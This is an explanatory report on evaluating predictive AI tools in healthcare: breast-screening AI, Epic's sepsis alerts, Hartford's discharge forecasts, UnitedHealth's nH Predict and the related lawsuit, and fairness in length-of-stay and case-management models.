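The result also comes from a single hospital, where sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, read images from one make of X-ray machine with version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers (about 45% for both). The newer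 version is probably at least as good, but nobody has shown in a randomised trial that radiologists work as well with it.

### A clinical tool with an operational aim

MASAI's software is clearly clinical, since it helps radiologists look for cancer, but much of its appeal is that it saves staff time. In the safety analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings for about 40,000 women screened with AI and 83,231 for a similar number screened without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the same pressure on staff in Germany, where screening programmes are short of radiologists and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

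Lång and colleagues explain that they set the 20% margin by considering workload and interval cancers together. In effect, they were willing to accept a small increase in missed cancers in return for a large cut in reading. At the rate in the standard group, a 20% increase would have meant one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Choosing the margin was an ethical judgement as well as a statistical one, and they made it openly before they saw the results.

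A hospital could easily describe the same software as a tool for managing radiologists' worklists. If it then evaluated the software as an operational product, it might count only the hours saved. MASAI's researchers counted the hours saved and, after waiting two years, the cancers. They did not measure how radiologists used the saved time. Jessie Gommers suggested in AJMC that radiologists could do other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times, but a hospital could also employ fewer radiologists.

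The way the software allocates work also creates a risk of automation bias. A radiologist who reads alone and sees a score of 2 has a reason to look less carefully, and no colleague will check the scan afterwards. Sánchez cites smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong or had missed a cancer. MASAI can't show how often this happened, but its main result includes the effect. If low scores led radiologists to overlook cancers, many of those cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers.

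### How a sepsis score becomes an alert

Epic Systems, one of the largest US suppliers of EHRs, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which gives each piece of information about a patient a weight and combines them to estimate the patient's risk. In 2022, Epic replaced it with a model built from many small decision trees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines and procedures.

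The EHR automatically calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, using whatever staff have entered so far. When the score passes a threshold, the EHR alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. The hospital chooses the threshold and who receives the alert. It can also silence repeat alerts for a few hours, because a patient who stays a full day gets 96 scores, any of which could trigger an alert.

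Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. To find out what a given score means, a hospital has to compare scores with its own patients' outcomes.

### The Michigan test of 2021

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the first model in 2021. They used records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

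The alert was also a heavy burden on staff. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. These figures are enough to work out the positive predictive value:

1. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 stays, a figure given by McKnight's Senior Living.
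2. The model caught a third of these, or about 851.
3. It flagged 18% of all stays, or about 6,922.
4. The positive predictive value is therefore 851 out of 6,922, or about 12%.

Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. About 6,070 of the flagged stays were false alarms, and the model missed about 1,700 stays with sepsis. The model was still better than chance, because if the hospital had flagged 18% of stays at random, fewer than 7% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis.

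Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic trained the model on billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

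### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would do before going live. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. This is a fair response to the criticism about false alarms, but not to the criticism about accuracy. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold, and its AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

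Epic also noted that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same patients as evidence against the model, since they were only 7% of those with sepsis. Both descriptions are accurate, and a hospital has to decide whether 183 earlier warnings are worth assessing patients in about 6,900 flagged stays, or 38 for each warning. That depends on how long each assessment takes and what else the nurse would have been doing.

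The strongest evidence Epic (2021) cited was an independent study in which the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This appears to be a randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues, who sent alerts to both clinicians and pharmacists in an emergency department. In a later statement to Becker's Hospital Review, for *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic said its customers had reported an improvement of about 40 minutes, and also mentioned a 44% reduction in the odds of dying of sepsis. A model that ranks patients poorly can still help if a pharmacist has antibiotics ready when the alert is right. But the benefit then comes from the alert and the pharmacist together, so a hospital that installs only the alert shouldn't expect the same result.

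A second Michigan team found a more basic problem with the first model after examining its scores for 77,000 adults (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). When the researchers used every score from a patient's stay, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

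Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Once those orders are in the record, the model can "predict" sepsis using orders that reflect the doctor's own suspicion. It then looks accurate in a study of old records but gives the doctor no new information. The first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

### The revised model

Andrew Wong also led the largest published test of Epic's second model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before going live. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of cases:

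| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

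The new model clearly outperformed the old one, which the researchers ran in the background on the same patients and which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new model also stayed fairly accurate when they counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis (AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90). In the cases it caught, its score typically passed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the health system.

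The threshold column is the table's best argument for local validation, because Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. The last column also matters. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without having had one. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alert caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients rather than 60%, though some of those left out may have been so obviously ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alert.

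The number of false alarms depends on how they are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers judge these models once per patient, although the models make a new prediction every few minutes. Judged per patient, between one in eight and one in four of the people the new model flagged had sepsis. The alerts are less reliable for a nurse who wants to know whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one such case.

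Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the same model before deciding whether to use it. From March to August 2024, its EHR calculated and stored scores for patients in 198,494 encounters without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with three commonly used definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, so a vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures.

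The model also performed less well on the patients who mattered most, those admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Under the sepsis definition used to train it, the AUC was 0.75 for them and 0.89 for all patients. The overall AUC was higher because two-thirds of patients went home from the emergency department, and few of those had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them as low-risk.

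None of this shows that the new model saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that measures them. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What each kind of test can establish

Researchers used four kinds of test on these two tools, and each answers a different question:

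| Type of test | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Compare scores with the outcomes of past patients | Whether the model can tell sick patients from well ones | Whether a warning would arrive in time, or what staff would do with it |
| Silent running | Calculate scores for current patients but show them to nobody | Accuracy, timing and number of alerts under real conditions | Whether staff would act on the alerts, or patients would benefit |
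| Live study without random groups | Switch the tool on and follow patients | How the tool performs in daily use, and how staff respond | Whether the tool caused any change in patients' health |
| Randomised trial | Give some patients care with the tool and others care without it, by chance | Whether using the tool changed the outcomes measured | Whether the result holds elsewhere, for a new version or for other outcomes |

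Retrospective tests cost little and are good at exposing a bad model. A hospital with a few months of stored scores could have found what the Michigan team found. These tests are much less reliable for showing that a model works, because of the blood-culture problem that made the first Epic model appear to be right 87% of the time.

Silent running solves part of this problem. The scores use only the data that had reached the EHR when they were calculated, and clinicians can't change their behaviour in response to alerts they never see. But it has to happen before launch. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both Epic models silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

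Once an alert is live, it affects the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct, because those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis. Early treatment can also stop an infection before it becomes sepsis, in which case a useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, but found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model went live.

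It is also hard to tell from a live study why patients did better. A hospital that installs an alert often trains its nurses and reviews its antibiotic rules in the same year, and any of these could reduce deaths. Random assignment deals with this because both groups of patients are in the same hospital at the same time, but it is expensive and slow. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its main result came out in January 2026, after a newer version of the software had appeared.

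A hospital can't run a trial of 100,000 people for every product, and doesn't need to. If a good trial exists, the hospital mainly has to check that the tool performs similarly on its own patients, which it can do with a few months of silent running. If there is no trial, silent running is still worthwhile, but the hospital is guessing that better predictions will lead to better care.

Even clinical tools often go without these checks. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 evaluations of such tools. Only eight involved live or prospective testing, and seven relied on retrospective data alone. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at George Eliot Hospital in England looked back at their readiness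 to launch two imaging tools, one for fractures and one for prostate scans. The hospital had met all its requirements on data protection and ethics for both tools, but only 67% and 50% of those on local validation, and 40% and 20% of those on monitoring and on rules for when to stop using a tool. The staff were assessing their own work, which makes the low scores more believable.

### Why these errors are dangerous, and how hospitals find them

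Both tools score an identified patient, so a wrong score can harm a particular person directly, and the harm may be impossible to undo. With sepsis, clinicians also have very little time to notice the mistake. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, and this urgency is also why the FDA treats sepsis alarms as medical devices. A radiologist reading a mammogram has more time, but once the radiologist has cleared a woman, nobody may look again for 18 months to two years, and a cancer can spread in that time.

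False alarms also cause harm, though it is usually less severe. A woman recalled because of one may have an unnecessary biopsy, and a patient wrongly flagged for sepsis may get antibiotics they don't need. Each false sepsis alert also takes a nurse away from another patient and makes staff more likely to ignore the next alert.

These dangers justify close scrutiny, which is relatively easy for these tools because researchers can compare the output with a diagnosis. In MASAI, researchers used a cancer registry, patients' records and pathologists' reports on tissue samples to confirm which women had cancer. Even most of the dangerous cancers that radiologists missed were eventually diagnosed, so the researchers could count them.

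Sepsis is harder to confirm, as the three definitions at Mass General Brigham show. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a culture taken and received antibiotics. If the model and the staff both missed a case and nobody treated it, the patient would not appear in the figures. Still, the Michigan researchers needed only stored scores and ordinary hospital records to discover that the first model was failing.

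To find any harm from an operating-room schedule, a hospital would have to compare patients' health under that schedule with their health under a different one, because there is no diagnosis to check the schedule against.

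## Predicting when a patient will leave: on the ward and at the insurer

Hospital records show whether a patient left by the predicted day, but not whether it was safe to leave then. A discharge forecast therefore seems easier to check than an operating-room schedule, but a correct forecast doesn't mean the discharge was safe. A patient can leave on the predicted day and be back in the emergency department a week later.

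The harm such a forecast can do also depends on how people use it. At Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, ward teams use one to prompt them to ask why a patient is still in hospital. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, uses one to estimate how long older people will need nursing-home care. Families are suing the company because they believe it used those estimates to stop paying for care.

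### Hartford's daily forecast

Every morning, a program extracts new data on each inpatient in Hartford's seven hospitals and updates a set of predictions. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes the models, which estimate the chance that a patient will go home, or move to intensive care, in the next 24 or 48 hours. They also estimate the chance that the patient will die during the stay, and predict where a surviving patient will go next, such as home or a nursing facility. Colour-coded alerts draw the clinical team's attention to the predictions. On patients outside the training data, the AUCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.925, depending on the outcome.

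Siwicki (2026), in *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics*, explains how the wards use the forecast. The team reviews each patient in a regular meeting, and the doctor then sets an expected discharge date. If that date differs from the software's prediction, the team discusses why. Suppose the doctor expects a patient to leave on Friday but the software predicts Wednesday. The team might discover that nobody has booked the patient's last scan, and book it. Or the doctor might know that the patient becomes confused at night and has nobody at home, so Friday is the better date.

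Daniel Kombert, a physician and executive at Hartford, told Siwicki that less experienced doctors may be more cautious about sending people home, which is one reason their patients stay longer. Patients can catch infections, fall, or lose strength from lying in bed during an unnecessary day in hospital, so a shorter stay can be good for them as well as the hospital.

The software's maker describes the product's purpose as operational efficiency, which may keep it within the administrative exclusion from US device law. But doctors and nurses consult it about individual patients, and some of its models predict death and transfer to intensive care.

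### Why stays became shorter

By May 2023, more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers were using the tool. The researchers reported that the average stay had fallen by 0.67 days, or about 16 hours, and expected Hartford to gain $55 million to $72 million a year. The refereed version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, gives lower figures of 0.63 days and $52 million to $67 million. The projected gain shrank almost exactly in proportion to the days saved, which suggests that the researchers calculated it from the shorter stays rather than measuring it in the hospitals' accounts.

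Researchers found that doctors using the tool started the administrative part of a discharge earlier. This is a fairly safe way to shorten a stay by 15 hours, because a patient whose transport and prescriptions are arranged on Tuesday instead of Wednesday can leave sooner without being any sicker. But the average doesn't show how much of the saving came from earlier administrative work and how much from doctors accepting patients as ready at an earlier stage of recovery.

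Hartford introduced the tool gradually, not in a randomised trial. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* cites research on "staggered difference-in-differences", a method for studying gradual rollouts. The method compares the change in places that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months in places that haven't. For example, if stays fall by 0.8 days on wards with the tool and by 0.2 days on wards still waiting for it, the estimated effect of the tool is a reduction of 0.6 days. This removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere, such as the end of a bad flu season, but not the effect of other changes the adopting wards made at the same time.

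Kombert told Siwicki that stays were about 5% shorter than before, and credited the tool along with other changes at Hartford, including standardised team meetings, clear discharge dates set by doctors, and a policy of assigning doctors mainly to particular wards. A 5% cut equals the study's 0.63 days only if the average stay was about 12.6 days, roughly twice the usual length in a US acute hospital. With an average of six days, it would be 0.3 days. Both figures could be correct if the study measured the wards that used the tool and Kombert was describing the whole group. As with the sepsis alerts that also went to pharmacists, the software may achieve less on its own.

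Hartford also has a commercial interest in the result. Hartford and the MIT mathematician Dimitris Bertsimas created Holistic Hospital Operations, the company that makes the tool. An evaluation by outsiders would be more convincing.

The evidence on readmissions is limited because it comes from patients treated before the tool was in use. Using data from January to April 2022, the researchers found that combining doctors' forecasts with the model's 48-hour predictions would have allowed 10% to 28.7% more discharges and fewer readmissions within 7 and 30 days. But none of these patients went home early because of the software, and some who would have left sooner with it may have avoided a readmission because they stayed. To find out whether the shorter stays were safe, Hartford would have to compare readmissions and deaths after launch on wards with and without the tool.

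### How nH Predict estimates nursing-home stays

Many older Americans get their Medicare, the government's health insurance for people over 65, through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. After a serious fall or illness, a member may need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also provides rehabilitation. The insurer decides how long to keep paying for the stay.

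UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long such care should take. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and produces a number of days (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The estimate can be accurate on average but much too short for someone who is recovering slowly for a reason the database doesn't record.

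Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died.

In 2023, the health news site STAT reported on internal naviHealth documents that set a target for staff. According to a summary of the reporting by Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, naviHealth wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let one person stay longer, but would have to shorten other people's stays to make up for it.

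A US Senate subcommittee also investigated, and its majority staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in the Lokken case cites the inquiry's finding that the denial rate more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

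The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how much of the increase nH Predict caused. Many insurers relaxed their approval rules in 2020 because of the pandemic, so refusals would probably have risen afterwards anyway. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which are both part of post-acute care. Any extra refusals there must have another cause, such as a stricter company-wide policy.

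The best-known number in the case is a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base it on their allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients were denied care, about 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won. Those appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The rate also measures the insurer's decisions, not how well nH Predict forecasts stays.

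The appeal rate may be more worrying than the reversal rate. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million denials across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Successful appeals corrected roughly one denial in ten, and nobody knows how many of the rest were also wrong. An insurer could find out by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

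### The lawsuit so far

The Lokken family and others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, their claims included breach of contract, unjust enrichment and bad faith. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reports that a judge allowed the contract claims to proceed in February 2025. Federal law overrode several of the state-law claims. The central question is whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims.

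UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and it told the court that the plaintiffs' requests rested on a "faulty premise". It asked the judge to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the judge refused. The role nH Predict played remains unresolved, and no court has found that it decided anyone's coverage.

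In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many more documents. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, reported that the plaintiffs won at least part of what they requested in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth must disclose how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. It must also provide records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about post-acute care, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. These records should show whether the 1% target affected what staff did.

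ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the order as a sign that courts may make insurers disclose how such tools work. That is only partly true here, because UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The plaintiffs may learn how staff used its predictions but not be able to test how the software produced them.

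The two sides are now also arguing about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers say one way to measure the loss is the extra premium members paid for a service they didn't receive. UnitedHealth wants to use the "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices that a regulator has approved. Elkins (2026), the magistrate judge managing the evidence, let the company add this defence on 1 September, and UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

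A trial is at least a year away. In May, Elkins (2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September she postponed one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to the others, so these dates may also change.

### Rules that require an individual assessment

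Medicare tightened its rules for private plans in 2023, for coverage starting in January 2024. When a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the plan refuses care as unnecessary.

In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained to insurers how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but it can't end coverage because of that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. If nH Predict projects an 18-day stay and on day 18 the patient can't yet climb the stairs they have at home, the plan has to consider whether they still need skilled care.

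California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, has similar requirements for health insurers that use AI to review care. The software must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely solely on data about a group. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so the act mainly helps people with other kinds of insurance and would probably not have helped someone in Lokken's position.

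These rules address the right problem, but it is hard to check whether insurers follow them. A doctor who opens a file and sees "18 days" at the top may read the notes with that number in mind. This is automation bias, even though a qualified person makes the decision. The rules don't set a minimum time for each review or require the doctor to judge the case before seeing the forecast. The Lokken case is also unlikely to settle whether UnitedHealth complied with Medicare's rules, because the judge limited the contract claims to the promises in members' coverage documents and Lokken's care ended before the new rules applied.

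### The same forecast with different consequences

Hartford's tool and nH Predict both estimate when a patient should be able to leave care, but a forecast that is too short has different consequences in each case:

| | Hartford HealthCare | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the forecast | The ward team and the patient's doctor | The insurer's care coordinators and medical directors |
| Pressure on staff to match it | The team discusses any difference, and the doctor sets the date | A target of within 1% in 2023, according to STAT's reporting |
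| Who saves money from a shorter stay | The hospital | The insurer |
| What happens if the forecast is too short | The doctor can keep the patient in hospital | The patient may have to leave or pay |
| How a patient can object | Talk to the doctor, or appeal if on Medicare | Appeal to an outside reviewer |

The most important difference is who can overrule the forecast. A Hartford doctor who disagrees with the software sees the patient every day and can ignore the forecast without anyone's permission. A nursing-home doctor can recommend another week of care, but the insurer decides whether to pay for it.

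Hospitals, like insurers, can benefit financially when patients leave early, because Medicare usually pays US hospitals a fixed amount for each admission and an early discharge frees a bed. Both also have some financial reason to avoid discharging patients too soon. Medicare penalises hospitals with too many readmissions for certain conditions, and a Medicare Advantage insurer has to pay if a member returns to hospital. But neither has to cover the income a relative loses by giving up work to care for a patient who came home too soon.

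Insurers have a reasonable argument for using forecasts. Nursing homes often earn money for each day a patient stays, so some stays are probably too long, and comparing a patient with similar people can help find them. This justifies asking a nursing home why a patient needs more time, but not disciplining an employee who accepts a good answer.

The right to appeal also gives patients limited protection. A Medicare Advantage plan must give at least two days' notice before it stops paying for a nursing home, and the patient has until noon on the day before coverage ends to request a fast review. A 91-year-old with a broken leg may need a relative's help to meet that deadline, and a family that loses the appeal may have to pay for any further days. Medicare patients in hospital can also appeal against a discharge, but if nobody tells them that software influenced the date, they won't know to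 question the forecast.

Hartford's tool could become more like nH Predict without any change to the software. Siwicki reports that the hospital introduced the tool into team meetings partly to support "accountability to the planned discharge date". Doctors currently choose that date. If managers ranked doctors by how often their patients stayed longer than the software predicted, the doctors would have a reason to follow the software even when they disagreed with it.

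### What to measure besides accuracy

A discharge forecast is trained on when past patients left, but its users want to know when a patient will be ready to leave. Past discharge dates are a proxy label, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one people care about. Some patients stayed longer because no nursing home had a place, and others left early because their insurance ran out or a relative could look after them. A forecast can reproduce these patterns accurately without being a good guide to when someone should go home. Data scientists at the University of Chicago encountered this problem with their own length-of-stay model.

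As with live sepsis alerts, accuracy becomes harder to interpret once staff act on the forecast. If staff have a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, a close match could mean only that they met the target. An insurer would make this problem worse if it retrained its model on the number of days it had paid for, because each early cut-off would count as evidence that similar patients need less care. Lokken's stay would be recorded as 19 days, although he remained in care for nearly a year.

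Hospitals therefore need balancing measures, outcomes that they track to see whether an improvement in one place causes harm in another. When the aim is shorter stays, the most useful are readmissions, deaths after discharge and return visits to the emergency department. A hospital needs all three because a count of readmissions leaves out patients who die at home and those who spend a night in the emergency department and go home again. The hospital also has to look beyond its own records, because some patients will go to a different hospital or die elsewhere.

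Savings are a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose 1,000 patients each leave 0.63 days earlier, which frees 630 bed-days. If an extra ten of them become ill again and return for six days each, they use 60 of those bed-days. The hospital still gains 570, so its bed and cost figures would look good even though the tool had harmed ten people.

Small increases in harm are hard to detect. Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year and readmits 15% of them within 30 days. A rise to 16% would mean 100 more readmissions, but would barely be distinguishable from chance when comparing one year with the next. For a group of 500 patients, the rate would have to rise by more than four percentage points to be distinguishable. Several hospitals may need to combine their data to check whether a tool is safe for a small group.

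A hospital should also decide in advance what results would make it stop using the tool. The Swedish breast-screening researchers set a safety limit before their trial began, and a hospital could do the same for readmissions and deaths. It would need to record those rates for several months before launch and, ideally, introduce the tool on some wards first so the others can serve as a comparison. Insurers should follow members after coverage ends, whether or not they appeal, and record who returned to hospital, who died and who stayed on at their own expense.

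### Checking the results for different groups

A forecast that is accurate on average can still work badly for people whose recovery or home life is unusual. Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, studied 62,243 hospital admissions of 9,618 adults with learning disabilities in Wales. Their model used information available in the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay for at least four days. Its AUC was about 0.76 for both men and women.

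For these patients, wrongly predicting a short stay is the more dangerous mistake, because staff may start planning for them to leave too soon. The model made this mistake for 22% of men's long stays and 23% of women's. Among men, the rate was lowest for Asian patients (19.5%) and highest for those in the "Other" ethnic group (33.3%). For Black men it was 27.3%.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The model missed only 11.1% of long stays among women in the "Other" group, but this probably means it missed one of around nine. The group accounted for just 0.19% of women's admissions, or about 57, of which about 30% were long stays, and the researchers used half of the data for testing. One more miss would have doubled the rate. About a quarter of the patients also had no recorded ethnicity, so a comparison of ethnic groups can't show whether the model is fair to those patients.

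Abakasanga and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the differences. Adjusting the model's cut-off score for each ethnic group after training produced the larger improvement, especially for men. Retraining the model with more weight on the cases that contributed most to the unfairness narrowed the gap in missed long stays among men but didn't improve the balance of false alarms. Both are worth trying when a gap is real. When a group has nine long stays, a hospital should collect more data before adjusting anything, because it may be correcting for one unlucky case.

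The Welsh researchers built their model specifically for people with learning disabilities, so the study doesn't show how well a general tool like Hartford's would work for them. A hospital would have to test that separately and ask why these patients stay so long. Abakasanga and colleagues cite research on about 2,000 people with learning disabilities or autism in long-stay hospitals in the UK, more than half of whom had been there for over two years. The reasons included both their own needs and failings in the system meant to support them.

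*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) used nearly nine million hospital records of people aged 65 and over in Ontario, Canada. It predicted which patients would stay in hospital after they no longer needed acute care, often because there was no place in a care home or not enough help at home. This happened in about 9% of cases. The best model had an AUC of 0.82 and ranked patients about equally well for women and men, for rural and urban residents, and for people with more and less stable housing.

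The predicted probabilities were less even across groups. The researchers recalibrated the model for all patients together, which made it more accurate overall but widened the differences in calibration between groups. When they then recalibrated it separately for people in stable and unstable housing, the difference between women and men almost disappeared, but the differences by housing and between rural and urban patients stayed above the 20% that researchers commonly accept. The consequences depend on how a hospital uses the score. The ranking matters most if the hospital helps the 50 patients at highest risk, but if it helps everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, poor calibration could exclude people in one group who need help as much as those in another.

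Missing information can also change a forecast substantially. For one patient with a 24% predicted risk of delayed discharge, Ghazalbash and colleagues calculated that the risk would have been 86% if the record had included dementia. A hospital that failed to record a patient's dementia would therefore see a misleadingly low score for someone whose discharge was likely to be delayed.

The Ontario forecast also suggests a better response to long stays than pressing doctors for earlier discharge dates. Ghazalbash and colleagues want health services to use it to arrange support, such as help with meals, bathing and transport to appointments, before older people deteriorate. An earlier discharge date doesn't help a patient with dementia who can't safely live alone unless somebody has found a care-home place or enough help at home.

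## Deciding who gets extra help: case managers and care programmes

Case managers are hospital staff, often nurses or social workers, who arrange what patients need when they leave hospital, such as transport, equipment or a place in a nursing facility. Hospitals rarely have enough case managers for every patient, so some use a predictive model to choose which patients get help first. Health systems use similar models to choose patients for care programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their usual doctor.

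A model used to decide who gets extra help can predict accurately and still steer help to the wrong people. This happens when the outcome it predicts, such as a short stay or a large bill, differs from the need the hospital wants to meet.

### The Chicago discharge model

Analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready. Marshall Chin, a professor of healthcare ethics there, describes the project in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The analysts planned to use a model to find the patients most likely to leave early and give each one a case manager to clear any remaining obstacles to discharge.

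They began with clinical data alone. When they added each patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), the model predicted short stays more accurately. But people from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so this pushed them down the list. Suppose two patients have the same pneumonia and test results. The clinical model gives them equal scores, but once it includes ZIP codes, the patient from the richer area moves ahead and may get the last case manager. Chin explains that the hospital would have given extra help to a mostly white, richer and better-educated group, although poorer patients needed it more.

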